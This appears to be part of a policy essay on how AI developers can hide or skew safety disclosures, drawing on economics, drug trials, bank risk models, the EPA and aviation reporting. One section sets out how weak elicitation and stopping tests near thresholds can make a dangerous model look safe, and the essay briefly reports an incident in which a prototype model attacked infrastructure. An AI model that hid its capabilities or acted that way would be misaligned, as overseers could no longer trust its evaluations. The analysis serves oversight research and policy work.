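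As more people use AI to read disclosures, firms that want to hide something will therefore probably rely less on length and more on vagueness or omission. There is too little evidence so far to show such a shift. OpenAI left the prompt out of its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and even a careful reader can't recover it from the report, but OpenAI may have had security reasons for leaving it out.

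Developers should be most tempted to bury facts in long confidential reports, because few people can read them. American incident reports need only a "short and plain statement", which leaves little room to bury a fact, though the statement could be vague. The model reports that developers give the EU's AI Office leave more room, because they contain a full analysis of a model's systemic risks. Rivals, journalists and most researchers never see these reports, so outsiders can't check whether developers have hidden facts in them.

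## Not testing, and choosing which results to report

A firm can't be blamed for hiding a fact it never learned. If the law makes a firm publish whatever it finds, the firm may decide not to test. If it does test, it can run several tests and report only the best result. Readers will then be misled even if every number in the report is accurate.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

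Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) illustrates it with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared two rules. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests its product may keep a bad result to itself. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested, so a firm with bad news can pass for one of Dye's uninformed firms. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish whatever it learns, but it doesn't have to test.

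In the following invented example, half of all products are safe and half are dangerous, and a firm doesn't know which kind it has until it tests. Its earnings depend on what customers believe:

- $10 million if a test has proved the product safe
- $4 million if customers think there is a one in two chance that it is safe
- $2 million if they think there is a one in three chance
- nothing if a test has proved it dangerous

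Testing costs $2 million for half of the firms and $6 million for the other half.

When disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so that firm earns $4 million. A firm that tests earns either $10 million or nothing, an average of $5 million before the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1 million, which it doesn't here, so no firm tests.

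When disclosure is voluntary, the firms with cheap tests run them and disclose the result if their product is safe. The silent firms are those that found their product dangerous and those that never tested. One in three of them has a safe product, so each earns $2 million. Before paying for the test, a firm that tests earns $10 million if its product is safe and $2 million if it is dangerous, an average of $6 million. This is $4 million more than it would earn without testing, which is enough to cover the cheap test but not the expensive one.

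The right to stay silent therefore makes a test worth $3 million more to the firm. Of this, $1 million comes from being able to hide a bad result. The other $2 million comes from customers' suspicion, because an untested firm now looks worse than it did under the mandate and has more to gain by showing a good result.

The table adds a third rule, under which firms must both test and disclose.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Mandatory testing and disclosure |
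|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that test | 50% | None | 100% |
| Products publicly proved safe | 25% | None | 50% |
| Products publicly proved dangerous | None | None | 50% |
| Products that the firm secretly knows are dangerous | 25% | None | None |
| Average cost of testing, per firm | $1 million | None | $4 million |

Polinsky and Shavell found that either of the first two rules can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because more firms test, so customers hear more good news. This matters more to shoppers, who might otherwise avoid a safe product, than to a safety regulator, who mostly wants the bad news that a voluntary rule lets firms hide. However, the model leaves out that testing lets a firm find and fix a danger, even if it keeps the result private.

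Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose. A later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, finds that this rule is not ideal when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers are in that position because they watch a model throughout its training and often have a fair idea of what a formal test would find before they decide whether to run it.

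In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, the two disclosure rules would work equally well if a firm had to compensate everyone its product harmed, whether or not it had been careless, because customers would then have no need to know the risk. Such liability is little help with catastrophic risks, because no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

### Requiring the test as well

The problem disappears if the government can control testing perfectly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms should then always have to disclose, since a duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. But officials would have to know which tests are worth their cost, choose tests that measure the right thing, and check that firms had run them properly.

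American product rules give an idea of how hard the last of these is. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A firm can therefore pass every required test without learning anything about closely related dangers.

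Firms that choose their own test tend to choose one that reveals little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. They also found that a higher pass mark could make the results more informative and reduce wasteful testing.

Stricter enforcement can also discourage testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled an agency that inspects firms and fines those that hid a result. Fines deter firms from hiding results, but also from running tests that might produce something to hide. Inspections further discourage testing because the public thinks better of a silent firm when an inspector finds nothing hidden, so the firm has less need to prove itself by testing. The best policy in the model may therefore tolerate some selective reporting,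 even if more inspections would cost nothing.

This trade-off argument assumes that nobody requires the firm to test. Drug makers have much less freedom, because they can't sell a new drug without trials. They can still choose which further trials to run and which results to publicise.

### The best of ten results

Every test result depends partly on luck, such as which questions come up or how a judge happens to rate an answer. If a firm reports the highest of several results, it is mostly reporting the one that benefited most from luck.

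Suppose a model's true score on a test is 60, and its results vary by luck around that score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the average score a firm would report if it ran the test several times and published only the best result.

| Tests run | Average of the best result | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 5.8 |
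| 10 | 67.7 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 71.2 | 11.2 |

The first few repetitions cause most of the overstatement. The overstatement also grows in proportion to the amount of luck in the test, so a noisy test is much easier to exploit than a precise one. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could instead test a dangerous ability ten times and report the lowest result, which would be 52.3 on average.

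Running the test ten times is good practice. The average of all ten results would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, which makes it far more accurate than a single test. Reporting only the best result misleads readers when the firm doesn't say how many times it ran the test. Disclosing that the result was the best of ten would remove most of the harm, because a reader who knew how noisy the test was could subtract 7.7 points.

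Selection also affects yes-or-no results. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one trial, it has a 40% chance of looking effective in at least one of ten.

A firm can also get favorable results without repeating a test, by choosing which of several different tests to report. Two equally good AI models would each score higher on about half of 20 benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models). Each developer could then publish an accurate table showing only the ten or so benchmarks on which its own model did better.

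Hiring outside testers doesn't by itself prevent selective reporting. Dranove and Jin describe research on firms that collect several ratings and publish the ones they like. The published ratings are biased even if every rater is honest and gets the answer right on average.

### Antidepressant trials

To measure selective reporting, researchers need a list of all the tests, including unpublished ones. Erick Turner and colleagues had such a list for their 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the FDA and submit the results. The study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

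| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the medical journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The journal articles made the drugs look about a third more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did.

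Turner and colleagues could not tell who was responsible in each case. A company may never have written up a disappointing trial, or may have submitted an article that a journal rejected. The 11 disappointing trials that were published as positive are harder to blame on journals' lack of interest, because whoever wrote the articles presented the results as positive.

The FDA had the full results and used them to decide whether to approve the drugs, but doctors relied on the journals to choose among those drugs. Years later, researchers used the FDA's files to discover the bias. A confidential record can eventually be useful to the public if it is complete and researchers get to see it.

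### Registering trials in advance

The main remedy in medicine has been registration. Before a trial starts, its sponsor enters it in a public register, along with the outcome the sponsor will use to judge success. Outsiders can then ask about results that never appear, and can see when a published article features a different outcome from the one registered.

*Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, an earlier paper by Dahm and colleagues, explains how a compulsory trial register combined with a voluntary database of results can produce full transparency. A sponsor with a registered trial can no longer claim that it has nothing to report. But firms also gain less from trials under this system, so they run fewer of them.

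One comparison suggests that registration makes a large difference to the results trials report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration was introduced, two (8%) did. Other things also changed over those years; for example, ordinary treatment improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. But such a large fall is hard to explain unless researchers had less freedom to choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

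Registers need upkeep and enforcement. TranspariMED, which campaigns for transparency in medical research, describes a study of trials that appeared in more than one register. The main outcome differed between registers in 13% of cases, and in a further 9% the description was too vague to compare. A sponsor with two versions on record can later choose the one that suits its results, though careless data entry would produce the same differences.

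Many results also arrive late or never. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post the results of most US drug and device trials. Congress passed it after scandals such as Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due, in a study published in *The Lancet*. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, which have less to gain from hiding a result. This suggests that much of the missing information was due to a lack of staff or interest rather than strategy.

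The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for failing to post results but rarely does, according to a campaign statement that Dahm and colleagues quote. Other countries are still tightening their rules. New British regulations on drug trials came into force on 28 April 2026, according to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*.

### Banks that estimate their own risks

Large banks resemble AI developers more closely than drug makers do, because regulators let banks build their own tests. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank may use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. The riskier its loans look, the more capital it must hold against losses. Capital is expensive, so the bank benefits from a low estimate.

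In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared such estimates with later default rates, using data on individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to the new system at different times. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the old fixed rules, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk their official estimates left out.

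Outsiders can sometimes detect skewed risk estimates before the outcome is known. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the estimates of American banks that shared the same large loans. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, their estimates should have been similar. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, gave systematically lower ones. The gap was wider for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

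Neither study could observe what bankers intended. Honest modellers make many small decisions, such as how much old data to include, and may stop checking once the answer looks reasonable to their employer. But random mistakes would not be more likely to lower the estimates at the banks that most needed low ones.

Regulators could use the same method on AI developers, by having two teams test the same model separately and comparing the results.

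### How to make a dangerous model look safe

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability. The tester decides how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work, which tools it can use, and whether to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which a developer can report without saying anything false.

If a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 10% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt per trial can accurately report a 10% success rate. But a criminal who lets the model try ten times will succeed about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Readers can learn little about the danger from the 10% figure if the report omits how many attempts the model was allowed.

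The results also depend on the set-up. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face break-in, ChatGPT's instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure far rarer. Reporting the rate with or without them would be honest, but the lower rate is relevant to ChatGPT's users, and the higher one to anyone who wants to know what the model might do without those instructions. Switching off the safeguards in the original test was the right choice for measuring what the models could do.

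The timing of a test also affects its result. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o over several months before its launch, using snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. An early snapshot may look safer than the finished product because it lacks abilities the model gains later, or more dangerous because it lacks safety training. Testers need time before a launch, so some testing has to use early snapshots. Readers can judge the result only if the developer says which snapshot it came from and what changed afterwards.

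In its report, OpenAI also says that it includes findings from outside testers such as METR and Apollo in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant. It may have good reasons to leave a finding out, such as having already fixed the fault, but a reader of the card can't tell how many findings it left out.

Developers are most likely to test weakly when a score is close to a threshold that matters. OpenAI, for example, requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model whose dangerous capabilities it rates "High", and before it further develops one it rates "Critical". A model just below "High" doesn't need those safeguards for release, so a developer gains from stopping its tests early. "Below High" is also the kind of pass/fail result that DeMarzo and colleagues expect, since it covers both a harmless model and one that nearly reached the threshold.

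Developers have ordinary reasons to limit testing. Thorough elicitation takes a lot of computing time and experts who are usually busy with the next model. Some details are also dangerous to publish, because a prompt that drew out a harmful ability would help others do the same. That can justify leaving out the prompt, but not the number of attempts or the amount of computing used.

A developer can also be tempted to exaggerate a model's dangers, since a warning can advertise the model's power. A regulator who reads a surprising score should therefore first ask which audience the developer wanted to impress.

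### Chatbot Arena and Meta's 27 variants

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns claims about what models can do. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, run by LMArena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. In 2025, a high ranking brought a developer a lot of publicity.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many private variants of a model under assumed names, and that the leaderboard didn't require them to publish every score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 43 including those on another leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard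 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

To find out how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four competing models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

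LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

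LMArena estimates a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also points out that users keep voting after a model's release, which gradually removes the bias. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger effect, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena is right that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose themselves, and the live experiment is better evidence than the simulation.

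The correction that LMArena describes works only because its leaderboard keeps collecting votes. It can't correct a score in a system card, which is fixed at publication.

LMArena also argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of choosing between versions that really differ, provided the developer then releases the version it tested. Meta didn't do this with Llama 4. An experimental version reached second place, but users soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder reports that the public version did significantly worse when it joined the leaderboard.

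Meta had labelled the ranked version "experimental", so it had not entirely concealed the difference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The record shows that Meta tested 27 private variants and promoted the score of a version it did not release, but not that it chose the highest scorer of the 27. Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, and a company can have many reasons to test variants, including ordinary product research. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a competing developer that believed the leaderboard was treating its models unfairly, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, did not dispute that private testing took place. It says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could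 submit as many variants as its capacity allowed.

Access to the leaderboard's data gives developers a further advantage. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, but there was little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard itself. Still, the result illustrates how a developer can raise a score by preparing for the test, without improving the model much in general.

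The proposed remedies resemble trial registration. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena planned a milder rule. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until users had cast 2,000 new votes.

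### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's most capable model is often unavailable to the public. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. The state laws require a transparency report only when a model is released. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the laws would never have required a report on it.

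For internal use of their models, large developers must send the state only regular summaries of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk. This is close to the rule in the worked example that discouraged all testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it has done an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for what the assessment must contain, the company has reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

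Two things weaken the incentive not to test. A developer can't freely drop an assessment it committed to in its own safety framework, though it can commit to less in the next version. An unwelcome finding also does the developer less harm because the summaries are confidential, so neither customers nor rivals will read them.

Arnold and Llerena would add minimum requirements for the assessments, and let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that no company is worse off for having done an assessment. They also cite METR's argument for reporting on a regular schedule. If a report is due only at launch, staff have to rush the tests to finish in time. If one is due every three months, a late test can go into the next report.

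### Tests that developers run and tests that they skip

The theory predicts that developers will be most selective about which results they report when a test is noisy and easy to repeat and nobody counts the attempts. Chatbot Arena in early 2025 met all three conditions. For tests of dangerous abilities, the theory predicts that developers will try less hard to elicit those abilities when a model is near a threshold that triggers burdensome safeguards. Many people suspect this happens, but there is little evidence because weak elicitation and a safe model can both produce a low score. Telling them apart would require the developer's internal records or a second team with access to the same model.

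Transparency indices don't show whether developers report their results selectively. In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, developers scored about 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall overstates the change in behaviour because the index had added new companies and changed some of its questions. More importantly, the index measures whether a developer discloses a type of information, so a developer that published its best result out of ten, with a clear description of the test, could score well.

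The prediction that disclosure duties discourage testing is also hard to check so far, because the American duties are narrow and the assessments are secret. Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026, after OpenAI's announcement, when no American law clearly obliged it to publish what it found. That is at least consistent with the model. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, suspicion had risen and silence had become more damaging, so Anthropic had more to gain from searching. If a law had required it to publish every case, the search would have been riskier, though Anthropic might well have gone ahead anyway.

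Wider reporting duties are likely to give developers more incentive not to look for problems. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis therefore supports adopting California's proposals on wider incident reporting and independent testing together. If legislators passed only the reporting proposal, a developer could reduce what it had to report by monitoring its models less closely.

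## Penalties, leniency and protection for those who report

A developer that tests its models properly will sometimes find something it has to report. It may calculate that a fine for staying silent would harm it less than reporting would. Legislators can change that calculation by raising the fine or by making reporting less damaging.

### When withholding pays

A firm that cares only about money weighs its gain from silence, G, against the expected fine, which is the chance of detection d times the fine F. It withholds the report whenever

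G > d × F.

If an AI developer gained $20 million by delaying a report until it had completed a product launch, California's maximum fine of $1 million would leave it $19 million ahead, even if the state were certain to catch it. The fine could be lower, since it depends on the severity of the violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). To deter this developer, the fine would have to exceed $20 million if detection were certain, and $100 million if the chance of detection were one in five.

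New York originally set its maximum fines ten times higher than they are now, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original $10 million fine would not have deterred this developer either, and the $30 million fine would have done so only if the chance of detection was above two-thirds. Europe's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €100 million for a company with a turnover of about €3.3 billion, so it could deter a large developer.

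A firm caught hiding an incident can lose much more than the fine. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may sue, and staff may leave. If L is the value of the losses caused by hiding the incident, rather than by the incident itself, the firm withholds when G > d × (F + L), where G is the gain from hiding it, d is the chance of detection and F is the fine. With a one in five chance of detection and a $1 million fine, L must be more than $99 million to outweigh a gain of $20 million. Customers who would leave on hearing of the incident at all don't count toward L, and the prospect of losing them gives the firm a reason to hide it.

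Insurers could add to L by making payment depend on disclosure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. But that report would go to the insurer, and officials might never see it.

### A lower fine for owning up

Higher fines have a drawback. Takáts showed that excessive fines can lead firms to report everything. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* how to encourage reports by lowering the fine for those who confess.

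Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the authorities catch one in five violators who stay silent. A firm that stays silent then expects to pay $2 million on average. If the fine for firms that report themselves is $1.9 million, a violator expects to save money by reporting. The lower fine hardly weakens deterrence, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule now expects to pay $1.9 million instead of $2 million. The authorities can make that difference as small as they like by setting the lower fine closer to $2 million.

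With 100 violators, the authorities would previously have caught 20 and collected $200 million. Now all 100 report and pay $190 million in total, and nobody has to investigate them. Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in the savings on enforcement, but a safety regulator may care more about learning of the other 80 violations. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

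The right discount is F × (1 − d), where F is the penalty and d is the chance of detection. In this example it is $8 million. If investigators already have enough evidence to make detection 80% likely, the discount should fall to $2 million. By this logic, OpenAI would have earned little leniency for admitting its role in the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

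In the model every violator confesses, but in practice many don't. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discounts on offer are often too small, that some people underestimate the risk or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. The last group is a particular problem for AI, because a developer whose incident left no trace outside the company might put the chance of detection at 2%. Staying silent would then have an expected cost of only $200,000, so the developer would turn down an offer to confess and pay $1.9 million. A single discount therefore works best on the violations that were most likely to be detected anyway.

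The American AI laws also leave little room to reward reporting with lower fines. They punish a developer for failing to report an incident, but an honest report carries no fine unless it reveals another violation, such as a departure from the developer's own safety framework. A lower fine also won't persuade a developer to report if it worries more about losing customers or being sued than about penalties from the state.

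### The EPA's audit policy

In the 1990s, several American companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless broke pollution rules. They told the regulators, who fined them. Other companies concluded that it was safer not to look for violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with an audit policy that rewards firms for finding and reporting their own violations.

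The EPA divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" part takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rule, and the "gravity" part is the punishment. Under the policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated. It waives 75% if the firm found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

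The EPA announced in 2000 that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that, in cases from 1994 to 1999, 91.5% of self-reported violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through its standard enforcement. Self-reported violations carried an average fine of $5,674 before any discount, compared with an average of $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in those it took to court.

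In one case, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

The structure of the discount helps to explain this pattern. If x is the gravity part's share of the fine, a firm that reports pays (1 − x) × F, while a silent firm expects to pay d × F. Reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − d.

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, so gravity made up 98% of its fine. Reporting therefore made sense as long as the chance of detection was above about 2%. For a factory that had avoided buying expensive pollution controls, gravity might make up only half the fine, and reporting would make sense only if the chance of detection was above 50%.

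Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and that firms may keep quiet about emissions because private plaintiffs could use the disclosure against them. They speculate that a few firms may have confessed to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, some of the worst must also have gone undisclosed.

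Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead more companies to report their own violations. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that had been caught breaking environmental law, and found no evidence that enforcement increased use of the policy. But every company in the comparison group had already come to the enforcers' attention, which could hide an effect. Other studies have found that facilities are more likely to report themselves after closer scrutiny.

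### What self-reporting facilities did next

The audit policy looks more successful when judged by what happened after the reports. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities that had reported themselves with facilities that had not but were in the same industry and had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. They then counted "one-time releases", which are escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as from a ruptured tank.

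Among the facilities that had to publish data on such releases, self-reporters went on to have 20% fewer than expected. Regulators also inspected self-reporters 17% less often. Releases fell by 23% at self-reporting facilities with clean records and by 7% at those with recent violations, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, because they cut inspections only at the facilities with clean records. The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), concluded that self-reporters had improved enough to justify the lighter treatment.

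These findings are compatible with those of Pfaff and Sanchirico, who studied the contents of the reports, while Toffel and Short studied the facilities that sent them. A company that reports a missing form may have found it through an audit that also checks valves and tanks. The report gives the regulator almost no information about pollution, but it can help identify a company that is looking for its own problems.

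The audits may not have caused the improvement. A new manager who cares about safety might both report old violations and replace old tanks, and the matching could not account for this. The facilities also supplied their own data on releases. For AI, the results suggest that a developer's reports of mild incidents may be a good sign about its monitoring, at least if its record is otherwise clean, but they are no substitute for reports of serious incidents.

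### Lower fines for firms that look

A lower fine for reporting violations doesn't help a firm that is afraid to look for them. An audit creates documents that a court can demand and employees can leak, so it can raise the chance of a fine even if the firm tells nobody what it found. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, proposed making the fine depend on how hard the firm had investigated.

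Suppose the fine is $10 million and an audit would raise the chance of detection from 20% to 50%. The audit would raise the firm's expected fine from $2 million to $5 million. If the authorities cut the fine to $4 million for firms that had audited themselves, the expected fine would be $2 million with or without the audit. The firm wouldn't have to confess to get the reduction, so it could investigate problems it wasn't ready to admit.

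An AI developer that logs everything its models do takes a similar risk, because the logs can later be used to prove what went wrong. Lower fines for developers that keep and search their logs would make monitoring less risky. But officials would have to judge whether the search was genuine, which is hard if they can't see the logs.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation protects individuals who report mistakes, partly by keeping their reports away from the regulator. American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can describe a mistake or near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

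The FAA may not use the safety reports sent to NASA to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a pilot is unfit to fly. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

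The reports can show how a mistake happened, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many pilots made the same mistake and didn't report it. The promise of immunity also distorts the sample, because a pilot who strayed from the assigned altitude in front of a controller has more to gain by reporting than one whose mistake nobody noticed. If reports double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or they may be more worried about getting caught.

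Researchers can use reports to estimate how often incidents occur only if they know what share of incidents gets reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. No comparable figure exists for AI incidents. Aviation's confidential reporting system has had little formal evaluation. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 government audit that found the FAA and NASA had no national programme for measuring the system's effectiveness.

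### Whether the bargain fits AI developers

Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, to run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. They would combine it with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Aviation has a similar division, since NASA's system does not cover accidents.

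A handful of frontier developers are much harder to keep anonymous than hundreds of thousands of pilots. Even if an account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board named no company, readers would be able to narrow the source to a few, and removing enough detail to hide the company could also remove what others need to learn from the account.

Offering leniency in exchange for reports might work better for individual employees, since a large developer has many engineers who could have seen the same event. But the state AI laws fine the company, so immunity from fines is less useful to an engineer than to a pilot. An engineer is more likely to fear losing their job.

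California already offers some protection against that. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the state's AI law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the protection doesn't cover them, and it probably wouldn't cover an engineer who reported an ordinary near miss either.

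Unlike NASA, the Attorney General is also an enforcer. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold firms accountable, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples. It warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and asks governments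 not to let voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report.

That request is reasonable if it means that telling a competitor about a weakness should not create a new duty to report. But it would create a loophole if it let a company avoid reporting a serious incident by discussing it in the forum first. The duty to report should depend on what happened, regardless of whom the company has told.

### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

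A developer may worry more about private lawsuits than about regulators. New York's law doesn't let private parties sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but a victim could still sue on other grounds, such as negligence. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but that alone doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy.

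Suppose an incident has caused $30 million of damage and the victims have a one in five chance of tracing it to the developer. If the developer stays silent, it expects to pay $6 million in claims. If its report would give the victims everything they need to win, reporting would cost it $30 million. The extra $24 million is far more than a $1 million fine for silence. If the law keeps the report confidential and out of court, reporting adds nothing to the expected claims.

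Such protection makes the developer more likely to report, but it doesn't make the victims more likely to receive compensation, even though the state now knows who harmed them. It is easiest to justify for near misses, where nobody has a claim to lose. After someone has been harmed, it is harder to justify unless the developer also has to tell the victims.

By August 2001, 25 American states had passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court to some degree, and most of them also offered immunity for self-reported violations. The EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw states' authority to enforce federal rules. Critics argued that secrecy would weaken companies' incentives to prevent and fix violations.

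A narrower rule could protect the report while leaving the underlying logs, emails and witnesses available to plaintiffs as usual. If the rule also protected the logs, a developer could shield its most damaging evidence by attaching it to a report. The European principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is narrower still, since it doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

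### Leniency and repeat offenders

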